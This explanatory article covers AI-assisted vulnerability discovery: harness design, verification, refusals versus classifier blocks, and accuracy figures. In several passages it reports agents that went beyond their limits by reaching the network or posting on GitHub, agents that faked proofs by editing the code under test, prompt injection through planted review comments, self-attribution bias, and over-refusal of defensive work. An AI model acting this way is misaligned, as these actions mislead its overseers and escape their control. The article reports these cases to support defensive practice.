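# Using AI models to find software vulnerabilities, and what happens when they refuse or review themselves

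## What is a software vulnerability, and why does looking for one raise a problem for AI models?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a computer. Programmers often introduce such flaws by accident, and much of computer security involves finding them before an attacker does. In the last few years, people have also begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find them. These models are trained on huge collections of text and code, and the most capable can read a program's source code (the text that programmers write), point to a flaw in it and often repair it. Their makers also train them to refuse requests that could help a criminal. This creates a problem because a request to find a flaw reads much the same whether it comes from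 someone who has to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it.

### A page that shows the wrong invoice

Suppose a web shop lets customers log in and see a list of their own invoices. When a customer clicks on an invoice, the browser sends the invoice's number to the shop's server, which looks it up and sends back the invoice. The programmer made sure that the list holds only the customer's own invoices, and assumed that nobody would ask for any others. But a customer can change the number in the request, and the server will send the matching invoice no matter whose it is.

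The fix is one extra check. Before sending an invoice, the server compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer, and if they don't match, it sends nothing.

MITRE's *CWE-639* describes almost exactly this case. It is an entry in the catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The programmer of its sample code took care to prevent a more famous flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field, but the code still leaks the invoices. MITRE advises checking the user's permission at every access to data.

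Kimai, a real open-source program for tracking working hours, also had this flaw until early 2026. According to Kimai's *API invoice endpoint missing customer-level access control (IDOR)*, the server checked whether a user had permission to view invoices in general, but not whether the user had access to the customer on the invoice. Any team leader could therefore read every invoice in the system, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28685* (2026). The developers added the missing check in version 2.51.0.

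Mistakes of this kind are called "broken access control", and they are common. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks them first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73% of the applications that its contributors tested had at least one such weakness. The true share is probably higher, because OWASP warns that its data mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically, and automatic tools are poor at finding these mistakes.

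### Exploits, catalogue numbers and disclosure

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability more exactly, as an instance of a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition includes any condition that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters for the invoice page, because probably nobody at the shop wrote down that customers may not read each other's bills. A reviewer, human or machine, has to work out that rule before noticing that the code breaks it.

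An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit built only to show that the flaw is real. For the invoice page, a tester with two accounts might show that one can open the other's invoice. A proof of concept makes a report easier to believe but also more dangerous to publish.

The term "zero-day" is used more loosely. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. People in the trade also call the flaw itself a zero-day, usually meaning that the software's maker has no fix yet. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find vulnerabilities work with software makers, avoids "zero-day vulnerability" and refers instead to newly discovered vulnerabilities for which no patch exists.

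Once a flaw becomes public, it normally gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Kimai's is CVE-2026-28685. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of them are software makers who number the flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's rules, they should not number a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. The same flaw in a shop's home-made website would therefore normally have no entry, and the catalogue leaves out a great many of the flaws that companies find in their own code.

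Coordinated disclosure is the process that takes place between a flaw's discovery and its public number. The finder tells the maker privately, the two agree on a date, the maker prepares a fix, and they then publish together. Sometimes a third party such as CERT/CC mediates. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the joint announcement typically leaves out critical details like the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an attack from it. Some people still use an older name, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* argues against that name because makers and finders each use "responsible" to describe what they wanted the other side to do. The process assumes that knowledge of a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders and that for a while it matters who has it, and the same assumption applies when AI models look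 for flaws.

### How people found flaws before language models

The oldest method is for an expert to read the code. An expert can work out what the invoice page is for and notice that a check is missing. In slides for OWASP, Ari Kesaniemi of the security company Nixu said that expert review certainly raises fewer false alarms than automatic review, probably misses fewer flaws, and gives some insight into a program's design. He rated automatic review better on speed, breadth and repeatability. There are too few experts for the amount of code, and AI has made that worse. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, report from Airbnb that the volume of code written with AI help increasingly strains manual review.

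Rule-based static analysis automates part of the work of reading code. A tool searches the code, without running it, for patterns its developers have described in advance, typically a path by which outside input reaches a sensitive operation. Such tools can scan all of a company's code every night. According to OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, they find well-known flaws such as SQL injection and buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data), but they raise many false alarms, find only a relatively small percentage of security flaws, and have difficulty with access control.

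The invoice page shows why, since it is meant to pass the invoice number from the customer to the database. The fault is a missing permission check, which a tool can detect only if someone has told it to expect one. Kimai's code would have passed even a rule requiring some permission check before every lookup, because it had a check that was too general. MITRE is more optimistic than OWASP and rates static analysis as highly effective against this weakness, though it adds that the tools find "some instances". The two assessments could both be right if the tools do well where a company has written rules for its own permission system and badly elsewhere.

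Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program. A fuzzer feeds it random or slightly damaged input, millions of times if necessary, and watches for a crash. It doesn't need a theory about where the flaw might be, and it is very good at finding memory-handling errors. But it needs a visible failure. The invoice page returns a correct invoice to the wrong person without crashing, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss this flaw. Fuzzing also misses flaws in any part of a program that its random input doesn't reach.

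Language models appeal to security teams because they could offer some of an expert's understanding at closer to the speed of an automated tool. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri make this case for models that can browse a company's code, follow data from file to file and reason about who should have permission to do what.

### One sentence, two readers

Kimai's flaw is that the server checks the user's role but not the customer. Kimai's developers need to know this to fix the flaw, but a dishonest team leader at a company that has not yet updated could use the same fact to work out what data they can read. No rewording would make the description useless to the team leader and keep it useful to the developers. Knowledge or tools that can be used for both defence and attack are called "dual-use".

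Requests, like answers, can serve either defense or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or from someone preparing to break in, since an attacker can also claim to own the code. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, use the similar example of a request to scan a private codebase, and conclude that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from the request alone. Settling the matter would require knowing who owns the code, who gave permission and what will happen to the findings. A model that has only the code and a line of instructions usually cannot verify any of this.

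Linder and colleagues distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it in their framework. They rate a plain search for common flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, because the attacker would still have to write the exploit. They give a higher rating to requests that also ask for the exploit. This seems right for many flaws, such as memory errors, which take real skill to turn into a working attack. It fits the invoice page badly, because anyone who understands that flaw can already use it. A policy of explaining the flaw but withholding the exploit protects very little in such cases.

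A company that makes AI models can therefore make two mistakes. If its models refuse too readily, people with legitimate requests lose a useful tool, and if they comply too readily, they help some attackers. Linder and colleagues point out that current models make both mistakes, refusing harmless defensive work while complying with malicious requests whose purpose the user has disguised. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had found that earlier GPT models sometimes refused to answer dual-use questions.

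### Refusals and blocks

"The AI refused" can describe two different events. In a refusal in the strict sense, the model itself declines because it was trained to turn down certain requests. The user receives an ordinary written reply, which may decline openly or steer towards something safer. OpenAI published an example in which a user asked GPT-5.5 to try out an exploit on a live website, and the model offered to help with "the defensive version" instead.

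A block comes from a safeguard classifier, a separate system that screens requests and answers and can stop them regardless of what the model would have said. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model, and uses them as one layer of protection alongside the model's own training. In a sample that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the blocked answer is empty and comes with the category "cyber" and a short notice that the request triggered a restriction. A classifier can also cut off an answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a different Claude model will usually answer a request that the first model's classifier blocked, and that developers can set their software to pass the request on automatically.

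The difference matters most when no human is reading the output. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block comes with a signal that software can detect, whereas a model's own refusal arrives as standard text. Suppose a company has a model check ten thousand files overnight. Its software can count the blocks exactly, but a polite paragraph of general security advice is much harder to recognise as a refusal. A carelessly written program could record it as "no flaws found".

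The same user can face both refusals and blocks. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to security professionals whose identity and work it has checked, but its *Cyber Verification Program* still warns them to expect some "model refusals and classifier blocks" in work that the rules allow. When a defender complains that a model would not help, it is often unclear which of the two was responsible.

### When the reviewer has a part in what it reviews

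The discussion so far applies to a model with no connection to the code it examines, but models often have one. Here, "self-reference" refers to three situations in which the model is connected to the code. The term is not established in security research, and the problems it covers are related but have no single cause.

The most common case involves code that the model wrote. The shop's owner might have a model write the invoice page and then ask the same model whether the page is safe. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a study by Fu and colleagues that found security weaknesses in 29.5% of Python samples from GitHub Copilot and similar assistants, though current models are much stronger than the ones in that study. If the model left out the ownership check because it assumed that customers would only click on their own invoices, it may make the same assumption when it reviews the page. It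 may also show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

A model may also review software that it runs in or that its maker sells. The invoice page could be part of the AI company's own billing system, or the model could be reviewing the program that controls which files it may open. Even if the model wrote none of this code, such reviews raise the questions of whether it would report a flaw in its maker's product as readily as one in a competitor's, and what it would do with a flaw in the program that is supposed to restrict it.

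Finally, the code may contain text addressed to the reviewer. Programmers write comments in their code, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. Someone could place a comment above the invoice lookup saying that this part has already passed its security review. A human auditor would probably become more suspicious. A language model receives the comment, the code and its owner's instructions all as text, so it can mistake the comment for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The author of the code needs no connection to the model and only has to guess that a model will one day read the comment.

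## How does an AI model carry out a security review?

The simplest way to have a model review a program is to open a coding assistant, point it at the source code and ask for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of millions of websites, started this way and gave it up. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the assistant did report flaws, but one session on a program of a hundred thousand lines usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places where flaws could matter. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context window". When the window fills up, the assistant condenses the earlier text and can lose findings. A coding assistant also pursues one idea at a time, whereas a thorough search consists of thousands of small, separate investigations.

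Security teams run the model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, splits up the work, and stores and checks the results.

### From an instruction file to a harness

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company's harness grew out of a single file of about 450 lines of instructions. The file guided a model through an audit of one repository (where a project's code is stored). Some agents mapped the program, others each looked for one type of flaw, and others tried to disprove their findings. This approach found real bugs, but one run found only about half of those that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. A crash could also wipe out hours of work, and a session covering one repository had no information about the other programs that relied on it.

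Cloudflare turned each phase into a separate agent, added a database that saves every result as it arrives, and wrote a program to hand out the tasks. About six weeks after the first run, the system could cover 128 repositories. The design lets Cloudflare swap models, so it uses whichever one is currently best. It has noticed that different models find different bugs in the same code.

Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes much the same process in six steps: threat model, isolated environment, discovery, verification, triage and patching. The guide comes with an open reference harness that other teams can copy and adapt. Anthropic sells the model that the guide recommends, and the guide's evidence is mostly anecdotes from unnamed security teams. Cloudflare's account supports the guide on most points, but the two aren't fully independent because Cloudflare was an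 early tester of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

A threat model is a document that describes what a program has to protect, who might attack it and whom it trusts. For the web shop with the leaky invoice page, it might record that anyone can open a customer account, that customers may see only their own invoices, and that the shop's accountant may see all of them. Without the last point, a reviewer could easily report the accountant's access as a flaw.

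Anthropic suggests having the model write a first draft from the code, the documentation and the record of past vulnerabilities, and then interview somebody who knows the system. That person decides what is trusted and which risks are acceptable. The model can't infer these decisions from the code, and Anthropic says misunderstandings about trust are the most common cause of false alarms. At one company, the developers dismissed 40% of the findings even though the bugs were reproducible, because they didn't matter under the project's assumptions. Another company's security chief complained that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

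According to the documentation for Anthropic's scanning plugin, a wrong statement in the threat model can also hide a real vulnerability from a scan. If the shop's threat model listed logged-in customers as trusted, for example, a scan could dismiss the invoice flaw as harmless.

At Cloudflare, an agent writes the threat model while it maps the program. It starts from about ten built-in types of flaw and can add types specific to that program. Later, an agent that wants to file a finding must first state who the attacker is and which boundary the attacker crosses. This gets rid of empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it.

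### Why the code under test runs in isolation

An agent can look for flaws just by reading the code, but to find out whether a suspected flaw is real, it often has to build the program and give it input meant to make it misbehave. Because a successful test makes the program do something its developers never intended, the computer running it should contain nothing valuable and have no access to anything valuable.

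The agent can cause trouble too. Anthropic describes a team that told a model it had no network access when it did, and the model discovered that it could download from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Another team's agent replied to a public GitHub issue during a scan. Neither agent was attacking anything, but blocking an agent's access is clearly more reliable than giving it instructions. The code under review may also contain text that steers the agent.

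Anthropic's reference harness runs both the agents and the target program in containers, which are isolated environments for running software. Ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. The harness adds gVisor, which, as Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* explains, intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in a separate, sandboxed kernel. The only open network connection is to the model. The guide recommends going further for the target program and running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, but Anthropic's comparison of the technologies rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if they are set up correctly.

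People still have to decide how closely the test environment should resemble the real one. One team's scan reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the company used. An engineer noticed this while reading the agent's log. Anthropic now advises teams to specify exact versions in advance, download everything during set-up and then cut the network connection. A team that can't build a realistic copy can have the model read the code without running it, but should expect to spend more time checking the findings.

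### Dividing the code and searching it

A model first divides the program by component or by the points where outside input comes in. The harness then starts many agents in parallel. At Cloudflare, about fifty typically run at once, each with one type of flaw to look for and a hint about where to look. For the web shop, one agent might look for missing permission checks in the code that handles invoices. The harness keeps each agent's task small enough to fill less than a quarter of its context window.

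Adding more agents without this division doesn't help much. Teams that tried it told Anthropic they soon got mostly duplicate findings. Cloudflare keeps a grid of program areas and types of flaw, and a separate agent creates new tasks wherever the grid still has little coverage.

Anthropic and Cloudflare both narrow down where an agent looks, but they differ on how much to tell it about how to search. Anthropic has found that long checklists make the results worse, and recommends explaining the goal and leaving the method to the model. Cloudflare's instructions still contain nearly all the attack scenarios and bad coding patterns from the original file. Neither company reports a controlled comparison of the two approaches, and the better one may well change with each new model.

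Agents search the text of the code, follow calls from one function to another and, where the harness allows it, compile and run small pieces of it. Cloudflare also connected a well-known static analysis tool, but its agents didn't use it at all in a month. They have, however, written 25,472 times to a "wishlist", where an agent can ask for something it lacks, such as a particular operating system to test on. A person decides whether to supply it, and the harness then runs the task again.

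A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because it may have failed. Cloudflare discovered that errors from the model's provider sometimes arrive as ordinary text, so its harness records the failed task as completed. The harness now reruns every search that ends without findings.

### What a model notices that a rule misses

Static analysis is good at tracing outside input to a dangerous operation. But OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that in the hardest vulnerabilities, the code contains a security check that doesn't guarantee what the rest of the program relies on. (SAST stands for static application security testing.) OpenAI gives the example of a website that compares a web address with a list of permitted ones and only afterwards decodes the address's special characters. A tool can detect the check, but somebody still has to work out whether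 its result is still valid after the decoding.

Kimai's check, which looked at the user's role but not at the customer, was also of this kind. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) gives an invented example even closer to the web shop, in which the code checks that an invoice belongs to the organisation named in the request, but never that the user belongs to that organisation. (IDOR, "insecure direct object reference", is the usual name for the invoice flaw.) A model can guess the missing rule from names and comments in the code and from how other pages behave. If the shop's order page checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and the invoice page has no such check, the programmer probably meant to include one.

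The same tests also show where models fail to follow the code. Semgrep, which sells a static analysis tool, gave coding assistants a simple prompt and no harness. When a program had no permission check at all, most of the flaws that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, reported were real. When the permission logic was spread over several files, or the web framework applied it automatically, all 37 of its reports were wrong. Typically the model read one function, saw no check and reported a flaw, although the check was in another file. An article on DZone adds that Claude Code did much worse on SQL injection, which requires tracing data through the program, than on missing permission checks.

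These were models from 2025, and today's are far stronger, but part of the difficulty is in the task itself. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses real vulnerabilities to show that reading one function alone is often not enough to tell whether it is safe. It also reports that just adding more of the surrounding code doesn't solve the problem. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes a substantial share of false alarms to models misreading what code means in a complex setting.

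A better approach is to let the model fetch what it needs. In *DREA* (2026), a strong model forms a hypothesis about a flaw, directs a cheaper model to look for evidence throughout the repository, and revises the hypothesis as evidence arrives. The paper attributes most of its improvement over fixed context to this active search. Cloudflare instead uses one agent to check whether the code is faulty and another to check whether an attacker's input can reach the fault from outside. The second agent uses an index of which programs call which functions, so it doesn't have to keep the whole chain of calls in its context window.

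### Checking each finding

One agent should search the code and report anything suspicious, and a second should check those findings and discard any that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic separated these jobs after its searching agents, when asked to do both, discarded real flaws that a separate check would have confirmed. The checking agent starts in a fresh environment with the code and the finding, but without the first agent's reasoning, which might lead it to agree. It is told to assume that the finding is wrong and look for the reason.

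For the invoice page, the checker would look for code elsewhere that checks whether the customer owns the invoice, perhaps in a component that runs before every page. If it found none, it could write a test in which one made-up customer requests another's invoice. If the program returns the invoice instead of denying the request, the flaw is real.

Agents sometimes produce invalid proofs that a bug exists. Cloudflare has seen them edit a program so that their attack works, then report the bug they created. Its harness therefore runs each test against an untouched copy of the code. Before an agent checks a finding, ordinary code confirms that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and proposed patch can be parsed. The checking agent can't file new findings. Later, a model from a different company, or at least a different kind of model, judges the remaining findings, which makes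 the finder and judge less likely to share a blind spot.

Cloudflare treats a finding that no agent can demonstrate as fake, although its published totals include a category for plausible findings that a person still has to reproduce. Anthropic advises keeping undemonstrated findings and marking them as unproven, since a failed demonstration doesn't show that the code is safe. Cloudflare's stricter rule saves reviewers time but discards some real flaws, particularly those that show up only in a setting the test environment lacks.

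### Duplicates, urgency and the report

Parallel agents often find the same flaw several times. One might report a flaw in the page that displays invoices, and another might report one in the page that downloads them as PDFs. If both pages use the same faulty lookup, this is one flaw with one repair, but if each has its own, there are two. Anthropic's method first uses a simple program to group findings of the same type that are within ten lines of each other in the same file. A model then compares the causes of the findings that remain.

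Cloudflare has too many findings to compare every pair for duplicates, so ordinary code first makes a short list of likely matches for each one. By June 2026, the company's harness had produced 20,799 raw findings, of which about 12,057 survived checking. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Of these, 5,442 were removed as duplicates and another 1,154 were low-risk or belonged to a different repository, which left 7,245 for engineers to handle.

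The next step, triage, ranks the flaws. Before the model rates a flaw, Anthropic has it answer whether an attacker can reach the code, what other conditions the attack requires, whether the attacker needs to log in, whether they can change data or only read it, and how many people the flaw affects. Answering these questions first keeps the model from rating a flaw as critical merely because its type sounds alarming.

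The ratings still depend on the scale. The invoice flaw is "medium" under the starting rule in Anthropic's guide because it requires a login. But *Use Claude Security*, the help page for Anthropic's commercial scanner, reserves "medium" for limited harm, such as exposing a few non-sensitive details. A flaw that opens every customer's invoices would probably count as "high" there. The shop's owner has to decide which rating makes sense, because a model that knows only the code can't. At Cloudflare, an agent gathers some of the missing context by searching the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to see whether the faulty code is in use.

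Writing the report takes little intelligence. The report gives the vulnerability's location, the evidence for it, the conditions for an attack and a suggested fix. In May 2026 Cloudflare still used an agent to write the report, but by June the company used a plain script.

### Repairing the flaw and testing the repair

Anthropic recommends writing a test that fails on the existing code before changing anything. For the invoice page, this can be the test with the two customers. The model then adds the ownership check, and the harness checks that the program still builds, the demonstration no longer works and all the older tests still pass. Finally, a fresh agent attacks the repaired code. It should also look for the same mistake elsewhere, such as on a page for credit notes.

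A patch can pass the new test and still be bad. The model might let only an invoice's owner open it, which would lock out the accountant. The shop's older tests would catch this mistake only if one of them covered the accountant's access. One team told Anthropic that its most common problem was patches so restrictive that they cut off other services. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

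Cloudflare's repair agent can prepare a patch and run the tests, but it can't merge the patch into the main code. A person approves every change. The company estimates that scanning a program of about 30,000 lines and proposing repairs takes roughly 14 hours. Human review takes additional time and has become a bottleneck.

### Commercial versions

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell this process as a product. Claude Security and Codex Security each write a threat model, search the code, check the findings and propose patches. The customer can edit the threat model, and neither product applies a patch without approval. Both companies recommend that customers keep using static analysis as well. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, so a clean result from one scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

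OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation shows some differences between their tools. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, Codex Security tries to reproduce each likely flaw in a temporary container, and any finding it can't reproduce stays in the results, marked as unvalidated, with a log of what the system tried. Anthropic's plugin includes findings in its report only after independent agents have analysed them. Anthropic's hosted service can trace a flaw through up to eight connected repositories. Its terms limit it to code that the customer's company owns and has the rights to scan, and exclude outside open-source projects. The plugin may also be used on code that the user has permission to test.

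The products also affect which models a defender can use. Anthropic's hosted service scans with Claude Mythos, but customers receive only the findings and can't question the model themselves. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page says that the cloud version includes Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes this access as having fewer unnecessary refusals for defensive work. The included access doesn't extend to OpenAI's other products. Both companies allow more inside a fixed workflow, where they control what the model does, than when someone types the same request into a chat.

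## How many real flaws do models find, and how many false alarms?

Before relying on a model, the owner of the web shop would want to know its recall, which is the share of the shop's real flaws it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its reported flaws that are real. The owner needs both measures, because a model that reported every function in the program as flawed would have perfect recall, but its reports would be useless.

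Most of the large numbers in the news come from discovery campaigns, in which a company uses a model to search a lot of software and counts the real flaws it finds. If people check the reports, a campaign can measure precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contained. Researchers can measure recall only on code whose flaws they already know. These controlled tests are much smaller than the campaigns, and their results are less favorable to the models.

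### From one flaw to thousands

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep team reported that its AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite this as early evidence that such agents have practical value.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old, according to Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic. The model ran in a virtual machine with ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but without a special harness.

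The team focused on memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because a crash makes such a flaw easier to confirm than a logic error like the one on the invoice page. The 500 are therefore mostly the kind of flaw that is easiest to confirm. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, then people validated each flaw. The researchers designed this process to keep false alarms away from maintainers, but they don't report how many suspected flaws they discarded.

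Their examples do show the model finding flaws that older tools miss. In Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, fuzzing and reading the code both failed. Claude then found an earlier security fix in the project's history and looked for other places that needed the same fix but hadn't received it. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, the programmer had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, and a fuzzer could have run every line of the library without hitting the exception.

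A later, better search can reveal flaws that an earlier one missed. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then tested Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Many of the 271 were presumably already there when Opus 4.6 searched, though some of the code was new and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

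The 271 come from Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, the programme that has given selected companies access to Mythos since April 2026. After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check most of these findings, only those in open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records.

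That part now includes more than crashes. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a further campaign in October covered 25 projects and found protections that had silently stopped working. Anthropic's list of published flaws also includes several faulty permission checks, similar to the invoice flaw.

### What "94% real" covers

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source campaign on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

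Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so the total of 37,966 candidates is not a count of vulnerabilities. In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) used figures from May to show that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 candidates. By November, that number had grown to about 31,600.

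The 94.2% may not hold for the backlog, because the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious, and the rest may well be real less often, though the dashboard doesn't show whether they are.

The firms also count a finding as real if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, say, normal use never reaches the faulty code. The figure drops further if the model's severity rating must also be correct. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical.

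VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, thinks the 94.2% is too good to be true. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites roughly 1,650 duplicate entries and 419 withdrawn ones in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck suspects that other people are finding the same bugs first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a second entry for a bug its own models already found. Such duplicates inflate a count but aren't false alarms, so this part of the criticism seems weak.

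The withdrawn entries are harder to judge. Anthropic may have retracted some of these findings, but it also withdraws an entry when the bug was already known or when editing the details created a new entry. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that, overall, part of it is valid and part relies on an interpretation the figures don't support.

### Four scans of curl

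VulnCheck has a better argument in curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. People have audited and fuzzed it for years, so new flaws are hard to find. In May 2026, curl's founder received a Mythos analysis of 178,000 lines of its code. His post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), reports one vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported that he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". But an excellent reviewer would also find only one flaw if only one were left.

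Later scans showed that more than one flaw was left in curl. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE, which sells a competing system, then scanned curl and sent 29 reports. Six of them became CVEs. Fort's article advertises AISLE, but the CVEs are public record.

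Anthropic scanned curl again in November, and its free service for open-source projects sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). A scan in August had found nothing, but that meant very little. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) explains that a large program can run in far more ways than any search can cover, so when a scan misses a flaw, it often just hasn't reached it.

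The November batch also shows how much precision depends on who is judging. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 flaws as low-severity. By 9 November, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. Curl's developers had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, and not yet ruled on the other nine. The six confirmed reports are 24% of the decided cases, far below 94%.

The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic's outside firms decide whether a finding is real, while curl's developers decide whether it is a security problem in curl. The developers bear the consequences of that decision, and a report they reject can still describe an ordinary bug. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. Curl is an extreme case because it has so few serious flaws left to report.

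### Airbnb's test on its own past flaws

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tried to measure what share of a company's flaws a model would catch, which none of these campaigns can show. They used flaws that Airbnb had already fixed. Outside bug hunters, hired testers and the company's own engineers had reported them.

A fixed flaw makes a good test case because it must be in the code just before the fix and gone just after. The researchers had a model check whether each flaw was detectable in the repository before and after its fix, and kept the 49 cases with a clear yes before and a clear no after. If the web shop had repaired its invoice page last March, the code from just before the repair could be one of these cases.

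The reviewing model then received the older code, without the description of the flaw or any sign that there was one. But it started from a list of files to audit, which makes the task easier than searching a whole company's code.

A second task tested whether a model could catch a flaw in a "pull request", a proposed change that other programmers review before it joins the main code. For each flaw, a model suggested which pull request had introduced it, and one of the researchers checked the answer by hand. This left 40 cases.

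On both tasks, the reviewer could read files, list folders and search for file names, for up to 60 steps. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the original description and judged whether acting on the findings would have substantially fixed the known flaw. The table shows the share of flaws found before and after the researchers tuned the instructions.

| Model | Pull requests, before | Pull requests, after | Repositories, before | Repositories, after |
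|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 44.9% |

The study's headline figures are 57% for GPT-5.5 on pull requests (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%) and 69% for Sonnet 4.6 on repositories (56% to 81%). The intervals are so wide because each of the 40 pull requests is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a slightly different set could have changed the result a lot. The researchers also ran each test only once, and the same model can do better or worse on a second try. After they corrected for making seven comparisons, the only difference that remained statistically significant was GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests.

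Another problem is that the researchers tuned and tested the instructions on the same flaws. GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts and descriptions of the missed flaws, then proposed better instructions. Instructions tuned this way can overfit, meaning they fit the test cases without working any better on new code. Researchers usually guard against this by holding some cases back, but the study had too few to do so. The tuning made little difference, as GPT-5.5 gained two pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 lost one repository, so the untuned 52% and 71% are probably the better figures to remember.

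In 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. These were mostly tiny changes, such as a single altered parameter, which often introduce permission flaws. Its score was much higher on the repository task, where the instructions required a full audit in stages.

In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 examined code that bypassed a permission check. Sonnet called it an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 worked out that a caller who had not logged in could act on behalf of any user. But three times, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing.

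Some of the misses resulted from limiting false alarms. On the pull request task, the model was instructed not to report doubtful problems, and in most of its misses it reported nothing at all. On the repository task, Sonnet 4.6 reported an average of five other problems in each case it missed. Some of these may have been real flaws that nobody at Airbnb had noticed. They weren't checked, so the study measures recall but not precision.

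Recall was measured only against flaws that people had already found. All three models consistently missed certain kinds of flaws, including errors in business rules and flaws involving data that had to pass through many services before doing harm. The results also come from one company's code, and one of the models tested was also the judge.

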